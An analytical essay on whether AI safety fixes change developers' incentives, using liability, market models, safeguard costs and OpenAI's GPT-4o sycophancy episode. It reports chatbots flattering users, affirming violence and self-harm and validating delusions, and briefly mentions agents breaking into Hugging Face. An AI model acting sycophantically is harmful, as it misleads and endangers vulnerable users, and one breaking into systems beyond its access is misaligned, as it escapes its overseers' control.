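# Do incremental safety fixes to AI products change developers' incentives?

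## What counts as a safety fix, a structural change and a shift in incentives

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) regularly change the safety features of their products. They retrain a chatbot that flatters its users, restrict what teenagers can do with it, test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, or pay outsiders to audit it. Researchers, campaigners and the companies themselves disagree about whether such measures change what is profitable for developers. Some expect each measure to raise the standard that customers, competitors and courts apply to the next one. Others think harm will keep returning in new forms as long as developers earn more by moving fast than by taking care.

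### The terms

A *safety fix* is a change to a deployed product, or to its release process, that reduces a particular harm without changing the market or the law. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice when they ask about cancelling a booking. The agency, or the supplier of the underlying model, can train the chatbot further until it stops, but every travel agency and model supplier still faces the same customers, competitors and laws. Much larger projects also count as fixes. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, switched on safeguards to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

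A *structural change* alters the rules, liability, ownership or competition that every developer in a market faces. Liability is a company's legal duty to pay for harm it has caused. In *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns for safer technology, policy analyst Pete Furlong points to the AI LEAD Act. This bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley would define AI as a product, so the law on faulty products would apply to chatbots as it does to cars. Clear liability rules can change how much risk a business will accept, according to the Center's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*.

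An audit that one company commissions for itself is a safety fix, but a law requiring every large developer to commission one is a structural change, even if the auditors do the same work. The law counts as structural because it is a *common rule*, a requirement that binds all competing developers at once.

An *incentive* is whatever makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person or company choosing. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, shows how incentives can work against safety. Researchers cited in The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* found that leading chatbots even affirmed acts of violence and self-harm. Sycophantic chatbots changed people's perceptions and behaviour for the worse, yet people preferred them and were more likely to plan to use them again. The researchers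 concluded that the makers "lack incentives to curb sycophancy". A company that measures its growth in daily active users, the number of people who use a product on a given day, may do worse on that measure if it makes its chatbot more candid.

An *incentive shift* is a rise in what a developer gains from safety, or loses without it, that lasts after public attention has moved on. Suppose newspapers criticize a chatbot for sycophancy and its maker retrains it. A year later the press has moved on, usage has dipped, and the maker lets the flattery creep back. The retraining was a safety fix, but it didn't change the maker's incentives. Now suppose hospitals and banks had meanwhile begun to write accuracy tests into their purchase contracts. The maker would then lose sales if it let the flattery return, even without press coverage.

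### Why a company may spend too little on safety

An *externality* is harm to people other than a company and its customers that is missing from the company's costs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, gives the example of AI systems used to make intimate images of people without their consent. The company keeps its customer, while the person pictured, who may never have used the product, suffers psychological and social harm. According to Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, xAI's chatbot Grok has produced an "explosion" of such images.

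Suppose a team asks for two more months to make an image generator refuse these requests. The delay would immediately cost the company money in wages, computing and sales that may go to a competitor, while most of the benefit would go to people outside the company. Even if every manager thinks the delay is right, it will look like a loss in the accounts, apart from whatever the company expects to save by avoiding lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. Concerned staff can win the argument for a delay once, but they will have to win it again at the next release, against colleagues who can support their case with figures.

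Some harms do hurt developers financially. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent wrote that market forces would probably push firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were likely. Another comment in the survey is that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a US nuclear plant, for fear of a backlash from the public and regulators. These are opinions, not measurements, but both can be true. A sudden disaster clearly traceable to one developer would cost it a lot of money. Bengio and colleagues see weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. If a million people each lose a little, few of them will sue, and if the damage takes years to appear, the company has already earned its revenue.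 Harm is hard to trace because the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user share responsibility for what a chatbot does. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can handle this.

Sycophancy harms the customer, so it is not an externality by the definition above. The result for the company is much the same, though, because people who enjoy the flattery neither complain nor leave. Sycophancy may even attract buyers, whereas a product's flaws normally drive them away.

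A developer can also underinvest in safety when its customers want more of it. Tsoy models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The provider's profit is its access fees minus the cost of running the model and its spending on safety. Accidents enter only the businesses' costs, as lost reputation or penalties. Each business has a cost per unit of *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive the remaining errors are, *n* is the effective amount of safety-training data, and β is a positive number that describes how easily the model learns. Each additional batch of data reduces the cost by less than the one before.

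The provider still has a reason to improve the model, because a safer model saves the businesses money and the provider can bargain for part of the saving through higher fees. But its share may not cover the cost of the improvement. In an example with round numbers that are not Tsoy's, extra training would cost the provider $6 million and save the businesses $10 million. If bargaining would give the provider half of the saving, or $5 million, it won't do the training, even though the industry as a whole would be $4 million better off.

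Competition among the businesses has the opposite effect. Tsoy finds that they generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. This counts against the idea that competition always reduces safety, but the result comes from a stylised market where accidents cost the competing firms money. Tsoy counts harm to outsiders only to the extent that it damages a firm's reputation or brings a penalty, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

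The accounts are an even worse guide for extreme risks. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a disaster that would bankrupt it ten times over counts no more in its calculations than one that would bankrupt it once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the race for market dominance and AI start-ups' struggle to survive reinforce each other and push care over such risks further below the efficient level. *Racing* here means developing or releasing faster than a company would if its rivals had to keep to the same pace.

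### Who expects what from safety fixes

Anthropic is the best-known advocate of the view that safety fixes spread and raise the industry's standard. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values the aim to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which developers have to compete to build the safest systems. Anthropic has pursued this aim mainly through its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy is a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards or pauses they trigger. It is also a *voluntary commitment*, a public promise about safety that the law doesn't require.

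In a review after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the policy had pushed its own staff to build better classifiers. It conceded that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. The review accompanied a revised policy with "more realistic unilateral commitments", so Anthropic had an interest in both the credit it claimed and the excuses it gave. Adoption was also uneven. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did, according to *Don’t rely on a race to the top*.

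In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford sees voluntary commitments as a step toward law, as happened in aviation safety. He wrote from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, where several companies were publishing frameworks, and doubted that this process would be quick enough for AI.

A more cynical view is that frontier developers maximise profit whatever they promise, because only investors who expect large returns can pay for the computing power. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, comes close to this view in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026): "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives." He still blames the companies. In his view, they stalled regulation for years, and the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their own commitments into law. Similarly, after OpenAI's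 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Public Citizen's J.B. Branch called it an illusion that voluntary initiatives could substitute for government oversight.

The AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation, objects to more than broken promises. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) think that debates over whether one AI system is good or bad miss the point. They would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, its link to Microsoft and the technology industry's business model are good for society. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, submitted to the US Senate's banking committee in June 2026, Myers West (2026) described a "race to the bottom" in which a few firms take risks and the public bears them through higher prices, lost jobs and economic instability. She noted that Amazon, Google, Meta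 and Microsoft expect to spend about $700 billion in 2026. Her requests to Congress were about financial oversight and preventing a bailout, not how a chatbot talks to a teenager, but her testimony helps explain why this camp expects little from safety fixes, which leave the same firms in control with the same spending to recoup.

The Center for Humane Technology's position is between these views, although its language can sound just as sweeping. Its policy director, Camille Carlton, describes current practice as "playing whack-a-mole with safety", where a company releases a product, harm follows, and the company works out what went wrong. She argues that companies design chatbots to keep people talking because the conversations improve the models, and better models bring market dominance. But she also compares small wins to snowballs that can start an avalanche, and Furlong expects social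 norms, laws and product design to reinforce one another.

Almost all of these people and organisations, including Anthropic, want some legislation. They disagree about what safety fixes do in the meantime and whether those fixes bring legislation closer.

### Three possible outcomes

A safety fix may change one behaviour and nothing else. For example, a travel agency might stop its chatbot from giving legal advice, then correct it again when it invents a refund policy. Each fix helps customers, but it gives the agency and its supplier no extra reason to look for the next fault before it embarrasses them.

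A fix may instead make the next safety measure more worthwhile. A developer that has built classifiers for one kind of dangerous request can probably extend them to another at a lower cost. When rivals adopt the same safeguard, the developer that went first no longer has a cost disadvantage. Wildeford explains that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so omitting a safeguard that most developers use becomes legally risky.

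A fix may instead reduce the pressure for larger change. A company with a published framework can show it to a legislator who is considering a binding rule, and a public that has heard about new protections may turn to other worries. Wildeford warns of "safety washing", in which companies make bold commitments under scrutiny and quietly retreat when their interests change. Even a sincere and useful measure can reduce the pressure, because it removes the most visible harm and leaves the less visible ones.

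One event can support more than one of these readings. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits company safety frameworks with serving as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This could mean that voluntary measures made binding ones possible. It could also mean that the companies in effect supplied the first draft, and that legislators might have asked for more if they had started without one. Choosing between these interpretations requires estimating what legislators would have done if no company had published a framework.

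## When a safety measure pays for itself: the developer's decision with numbers

A company can remove or weaken a safety measure at any time after release, so in effect it decides every month whether to keep it. Suppose it decides on money alone. It will keep the measure if

*L* + *R* + *W* > *C* + *U*

All five letters stand for dollars a month. *L* is the legal cost the measure avoids, *R* is revenue from customers who value it, and *W* is the damage to the company if people saw it withdraw the measure. Against these, *C* is the running cost and *U* is the revenue lost to rivals because the measure makes the product slower, stricter or less pleasant to use.

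*L* is an expected cost. If a lawsuit would cost $200 million and the measure lowers the chance of a lawsuit in a given month by half a percentage point, the measure saves an expected $1 million that month. The calculation excludes money already spent on designing the measure, because removing the measure would not recover it. A company may therefore keep a safeguard that it would not build today.

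An incentive shift here is a lasting change in one of the five amounts that gives the company more reason to keep the measure. The accuracy tests in the hospitals' and banks' contracts would raise *R* permanently, while a scandal usually raises *L* only until the attention fades.

Real companies don't know these amounts precisely, and some executives will keep a measure that loses money because they believe in it. The inequality then shows how much the company loses each month by keeping the measure, and that loss will matter when investors press for higher profits or a new chief executive takes over.

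### A worked example

Suppose a company retrains its chatbot to flatter users less. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars a month. Extra testing and monitoring cost 1. Some users who liked the flattery move to a rival, which costs 3. The measure avoids legal costs of 1 in quiet times and 6 while journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers are looking into chatbots. To keep things simple, suppose also that no customer pays extra for the measure and nobody would notice if the company dropped it, so *R* and *W* are zero.

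| Situation | Legal cost avoided | Running cost | Lost usage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under scrutiny | 6 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Quiet times | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Quiet times, higher legal risk | 4.5 | 1 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Quiet times, rivals adopt the measure too | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Quiet times, running cost falls | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | −2.2 |
| Quiet times, rivals adopt it and running cost falls | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |

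The company adopts the measure during the scandal, when it is worth 2 a month, and drops it afterwards, when it loses 3 a month. The managers need not be cynical to do this. They make the same calculation both times, but *L* has fallen from 6 to 1.

The company could still gain from withdrawing the measure even if people noticed. Suppose a visible withdrawal would cause a one-time loss of $18 million in cancelled subscriptions. Keeping the measure costs $3 million every month, so the company gains from withdrawing it if it expects the quiet period to last more than six months. It can also weaken the measure gradually so that fewer people notice. If instead a long contract tied the company to the measure, it would have to average over months with and without scrutiny, and the measure would pay for itself only if scrutiny lasted more than 60% of the time.

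Two changes in the table would make the measure last. First, legal risk may stay high after press coverage ends, so the measure still avoids $4.5 million a month in expected losses. To do that with the $200 million lawsuit, it would have to make a suit 2.25 percentage points less likely every month. Second, rivals may adopt the measure too, so users who miss the flattery can't find it elsewhere and lost usage falls to $0.5 million a month. The measure would still lose $0.5 million a month, but if its running cost also fell from $1 million to $0.2 million, it would gain $0.3 million.

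Cheaper engineering alone would not make this measure pay for itself. Even if the measure cost nothing to run, the company would still lose 2 a month, because most of the cost comes from users who prefer the less safe product. This is usually true of measures against sycophancy, whereas a filter for weapons requests affects few ordinary users, and its main cost may well be computing.

The example also shows why it's hard to infer incentives from behaviour. If legal risk in quiet times rose from 1 to 3, the company would have a stronger incentive to keep the measure, but the measure would still lose 1 a month and the company would still drop it. The next change, perhaps a modest one, could then make the measure worth keeping. Conversely, a measure may survive for two years only because scrutiny has lasted that long.

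### A model supplier and its client firms

So far one company has borne every cost and collected every benefit. In the market that Tsoy describes, competing travel agencies and their shared chatbot supplier divide them. The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It bargains with each client firm separately over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
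4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell, and prices settle where buyers take everything on offer.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the steps in reverse, starting with the competition among the firms.

Tsoy's formula for a firm's cost per unit is *c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β. If a booking costs a travel agency $10 with a perfectly trained chatbot (*a*), the penalty for errors starts at $8 (*b*), and β is 0.5, then the booking costs $18 with one batch of safety data, $14 with four, $12 with sixteen and $11 with sixty-four. Halving the penalty takes four times as much data. The firm's own data and the provider's both count toward *n*, but Tsoy discounts the provider's because general examples fit a travel agency's needs less well.

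Client firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because the sales that a safer firm takes from its competitors cancel out across the industry. As an illustration, Tsoy's formulas can be applied with β = 1, firms whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and a provider that does little training of its own. With two such firms, each would use about 15% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. With five, each would use about 53% more. As the number of firms grows, each earns less and so has less to gain from a cheaper, safer product. In the model, a firm's own target for safety data therefore falls as rivals are added, though it stays above the level that would be best for the industry.

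The provider is in a weaker position because it spends its training money before it bargains, so a client need not compensate it for that spending. The clients would gain as a group from paying for more training, but each negotiates alone.

As long as clients do some safety training themselves, they cut it back when the provider does more. If an agency wants 100 units of useful safety data and the provider raises its contribution from 30 to 50, the agency lowers its own from 70 to 50. The agency saves money, and customers see as many accidents as before. Accidents fall only once the provider does so much that the clients stop training. This can happen with enough clients, because one round of the provider's training serves them all and the provider collects a little from each.

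A minimum standard for finished products has no effect if it is below the safety level the market already reaches. Above that level, it raises total safety investment, and the provider doesn't reduce its share in response. A standard for the provider's model never lowers total investment either, but if clients are still adding to the training, it may leave the total unchanged and save them money. Tsoy contrasts these results with an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one client, in which weak regulation made safety worse. In Tsoy's model, very strict standards may lead clients not to use AI at all and the provider to leave the market.

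In the model, moving existing liability from clients to the provider changes only the fees, which rise to cover it. Adding new liability increases investment if training can prevent the accidents it covers. Otherwise, the extra cost mostly reduces profits and therefore the incentive to invest.

These results depend on assumptions that favor the market. Regulators enforce the standards perfectly, the client firms are all alike, and AI gives them only a small cost advantage over firms without it. More safety training also never makes the chatbot less useful, so the model omits *U*, the term that made the measure unprofitable in the worked example. The model suits harms like bad legal advice and abusive replies, which become steadily rarer with more data. It leaves out catastrophic risks, where a single failure could matter more than all the ordinary accidents together and nobody can use past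 claims to estimate the savings.

### How cheap safeguards have become

The best public figures on running cost come from Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) described a prototype that needed a lot of extra computing and refused too many harmless requests, and an updated version whose extra computing was "moderate". *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later put the updated version's extra computing at 23.7% and announced a replacement that adds about 1%.

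Suppose a product's computing bill is $10 million a month. The older system would add $2.37 million to it, and the newer one about $100,000. In quiet times, a safeguard might avoid $1 million a month in legal costs. If neither system drove users away, the developer would then lose $1.37 million a month with the older system and gain about $900,000 with the newer one. The 23.7% and 1% figures may not be strictly comparable, because Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to one model, Claude Opus 4.0. Even so, the drop is far steeper than the fall from 1 to 0.2 in the worked example.

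Most of the saving comes from checking some conversations less thoroughly than others. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the announcement, compares four designs. The first uses separate programs to check requests and answers. The second replaces them with a single classifier that reads both sides of a conversation, which worked better but needed 50% more computing. The third first screens conversations with a classifier that needs less computing, and passes only suspicious ones to the more demanding classifier. The fourth does the first check with a probe, a very small program that reads signals the main model has already computed while writing its answer.

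An earlier experiment had a similar result. Anthropic researchers estimated that using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise running costs by about 25%. Their best alternative reused the larger model's calculations and added about as much computation as one extra layer of the network.

The new system uses less computing and also annoys customers less, because it refuses fewer harmless queries. The earlier version, which added 23.7% to computing, made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, or about one in 260. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new one refused 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

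OpenAI has reported much heavier spending. According to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), models that reason about whether content breaks its rules took up as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing for these checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are. From outside, this can look like the worked example, in which a company relaxes a measure once attention has moved on. It may equally be good engineering, since a developer knows least about a product's risks on the day it comes out. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know whether the company relaxed the rules because of what it found.

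OpenAI also released a version of this tool that other companies can download and modify for free. This makes the measure cheaper to copy, but OpenAI warns that the tool can be slow and expensive to run on everything, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may perform better on complex risks.

The companies would have made none of these savings if they had stopped using the safeguards after the first expensive version. Anthropic says its safety framework helped motivate this work, which suggests one way a temporary reason can have a permanent effect. A company keeps an expensive measure because of a promise or a scandal, its engineers get frustrated with the cost and reduce it, and by the time the pressure fades the measure is cheap enough to keep.

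Google DeepMind's safety research explicitly aims to reduce the disadvantages of safer designs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring how much slower, more expensive or less capable a safer design is under realistic conditions, then improving it to narrow the gap. Some safer designs may have no gap. For example, models that write out their reasoning before answering perform better, and the written reasoning makes them easier to oversee.

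### Do companies spend cheaper safety on speed?

Cheaper safety measures may not make the world safer if companies respond by taking new risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic version of this argument about cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required manufacturers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths overall, because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully and more pedestrians and other people outside the cars died. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman 1975) argues that drivers took more risks because the rules had made accidents less harmful to them.

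Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to several studies in which seat belts and design standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find that drivers offset some of the benefit, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" this effect. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no sign of the effect.

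Seat-belt laws offer a cleaner test because US states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the official estimate, and found no significant support for the idea that drivers compensated by driving less carefully. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. In most versions of the analysis, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise. Some versions that gave more weight to populous states showed a rise after states tightened an existing law, so the evidence against Peltzman isn't unanimous.

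The question was never quite settled, partly because of the data. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests had found some offsetting behaviour but used totals for whole states or countries, which cannot show what any one driver did.

Racing drivers are more like AI developers than commuters are, because they compete with each other. A racing driver who feels safer and drives a little faster may win the race, while a commuter may only get home a minute earlier. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* tests Peltzman's idea on Formula One. As the cars became safer, the drivers became more reckless, and the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

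*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance available at each level of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system with a performance score of 100 carries a 10% chance of disaster, and a breakthrough lowers that to 5%. A company could keep the score at 100 and halve the risk. But if a system scoring 130 now carries a 10% chance of disaster, and a rival might build one first, the company may choose 130. Customers would then get a better product, while everyone else would face the same risk as before.

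Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains when companies don't trade a safety improvement for more performance. Companies that care little about safety will already be pushing performance as far as they can, so the improvement lowers risk. Companies that were holding back out of caution can respond by pushing performance further. A small improvement may encourage them to take more risk, and only a large one is sure to leave the world safer. In rare cases total risk rises, but this requires restrictive assumptions about how companies win the race and about the improvement working equally well at every level of performance.

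This seems to me the most useful result in the debate, because it indicates which fixes to worry about.

If a developer has never delayed a release because of the harm AI-made intimate images do to the people pictured, a filter for such images should be close to a pure gain, because the developer has no caution to relax. The outcome may differ for weapons risks at a company with a safety framework. If the framework is delaying the release of a more capable model, a cheap classifier removes a reason to wait. The classifier still blocks dangerous requests, but it also brings the release forward.

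*AI Safety* (2024) illustrates an extreme version of the argument with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher, so giving it to her makes the fall worse. Similarly, if AI systems are certain to fail eventually, and more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, then safety measures that delay the first failure do harm. The argument is valid, but it depends on both assumptions. The climber should have the chalk if the extra time lets her set up a rope, or if she may not fall at all.

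Another worry is that only careful companies will use new safeguards. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)*, a forum post whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that without regulation, cautious laboratories adopt each new safeguard and slow down while reckless ones pull ahead. The post concedes that its weakest premise is that safety standards slow a company much. Classifiers now take less computing, which bears on that premise. A safeguard that takes 1% of computing will hardly decide who leads, although one that takes 16%, or delays a release by months, might.

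The best-known dispute over a real case is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a step towards making AI do what people want. Critics say its main effect was to make chatbots good enough to sell.

In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defends the work, Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. He later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which he called "economically unviable" and believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Christiano replied that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well,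 and that ChatGPT took off because it was free, easy to use and far better than the public expected of AI. He thought other companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would only have led to faster progress later.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they had seemed to once they clarified their terms. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano accepted. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AI as capable as people would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the money would have a larger effect, because much of it would go directly to building such systems, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. All of these are guesses by people with a stake in the argument, and nobody can test what would have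 happened in 2022 without RLHF.

RLHF raised *R*, the customer revenue in the inequality, by enough that no developer needed a scandal or a lawsuit to keep using it. That revenue also gave developers a reason to build and release the next model sooner. A filter that only stops misuse brings in little revenue from ordinary customers, so it does less to speed up development, and whether developers keep it depends more on low running costs and legal risk.

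## Customers: whether users reward or punish a safer product

The worked example assumed that a less flattering chatbot would cost its maker $3 million a month in departing users, and that no customer would pay extra for it. There is evidence on both assumptions from ChatGPT, which OpenAI made more flattering and then less flattering within a single year. Employees have described how users responded each time.

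### The update that won its tests

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalls that some colleagues didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

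That month engineers built many versions of an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. They ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, giving each version to a small share of users and watching how they responded. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought something was off. It flattered users extravagantly and was too eager to keep conversations going. Three employees told the reporters that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), differs slightly. It says that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Both accounts say that the company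 released the update because the users who tried it liked it.

As in RLHF, OpenAI trains its models to give answers that score well, but the score combines several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

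The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. People began complaining almost at once and posted examples of absurd praise. When one user asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

That earlier version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said that the last couple of updates, which included the March one, had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". But the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The company therefore withdrew the version that people were mocking and went back to the March one, which was less sycophantic.

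OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality problems block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The promise addressed the decision that went wrong in April, but returning users remained just as valuable to the company.

### The safer model and the users who missed the old one

OpenAI already had reason to worry about heavy use. Its safety staff and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may turn to the chatbot more, so this does not prove that it harmed them, but it does mean that a rise in usage can include people who are doing badly. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, defended the measure,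 saying that people return to a product because it is useful.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI.

That month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The reporters attribute the change to the MIT research, the April embarrassment and the accounts of troubled users that the company was receiving.

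Some users hated GPT-5. They found it cold, and several felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his message on Reddit: "ok, we hear you all on 4o". GPT-5 remained the default, so most people kept the safer model, while the most attached users got back the one that had worried the company.

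In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could therefore make ChatGPT friendlier again. By the end of November customers could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". In October Turley had also declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told the reporters he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

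The strongest public evidence that a safety fix can make a developer lose users is that the head of the product told his own staff so. But this is an executive's diagnosis, not an experimental result. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides flattery, and rivals' products were also improving. The goal didn't cancel OpenAI's promise to block sycophantic launches, and staff could meet the goal by making answers faster or more useful. However, they would be weighing any future doubts about a popular version against a numerical target with a deadline.

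The pressure increased in December, when Altman declared a "code red", telling employees that it was a critical time for ChatGPT and that OpenAI would delay other work, including its advertising plans, to improve it (Fortune, 2025). *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that he wanted to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks. A news report reposted on the blog of Low (2025) links this push to OpenAI's earlier use of user feedback in training, saying Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now enjoy the benefits. It also quotes one person who had worked on GPT-4o describing the model's effect on daily users as "a 'wow' bump". The blog is a weak source, but people involved in training GPT-4o who spoke to the Wall Street Journal also credited the model with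 big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025.

### Why OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it did. There are three explanations for the decision.

OpenAI (2026) said it retired GPT-4o because use had fallen. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered the warmth and creative help its admirers had asked for. According to people briefed on the decision, officials had also said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move people to safer models (Wall Street Journal, republished in To Vima). Lawyers for the plaintiffs suing OpenAI credited their lawsuits, 13 of which a California judge had just consolidated.

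The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o, because OpenAI's own restrictions had caused much of the decline. Since August, only customers paying at least $20 a month had been able to use the model, and they had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat. The number of remaining users still mattered commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at about 100,000 a day, and the Journal thought there could be hundreds of thousands. If 100,000 people on the $20 plan had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month. Its lawyers could weigh that loss against the cost of defending a growing number of lawsuits about the model.

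In the inequality, *U* had shrunk and *L* had grown, so falling use and lawsuits may both have been necessary for the company to retire the model. In August, when it faced fewer lawsuits and far more people used the model, it had tried to retire it and reversed the decision within days. By February it had also made the newer models warmer. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which of these changes was decisive, and people who took part in the decision may disagree.

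The warmer models make the outcome harder to judge. They restored part of what had made the most troublesome model popular, which let OpenAI drop that model. A good doctor can be kind while delivering bad news, so warmth is different from sycophancy, but the two may be hard to separate in a language model.

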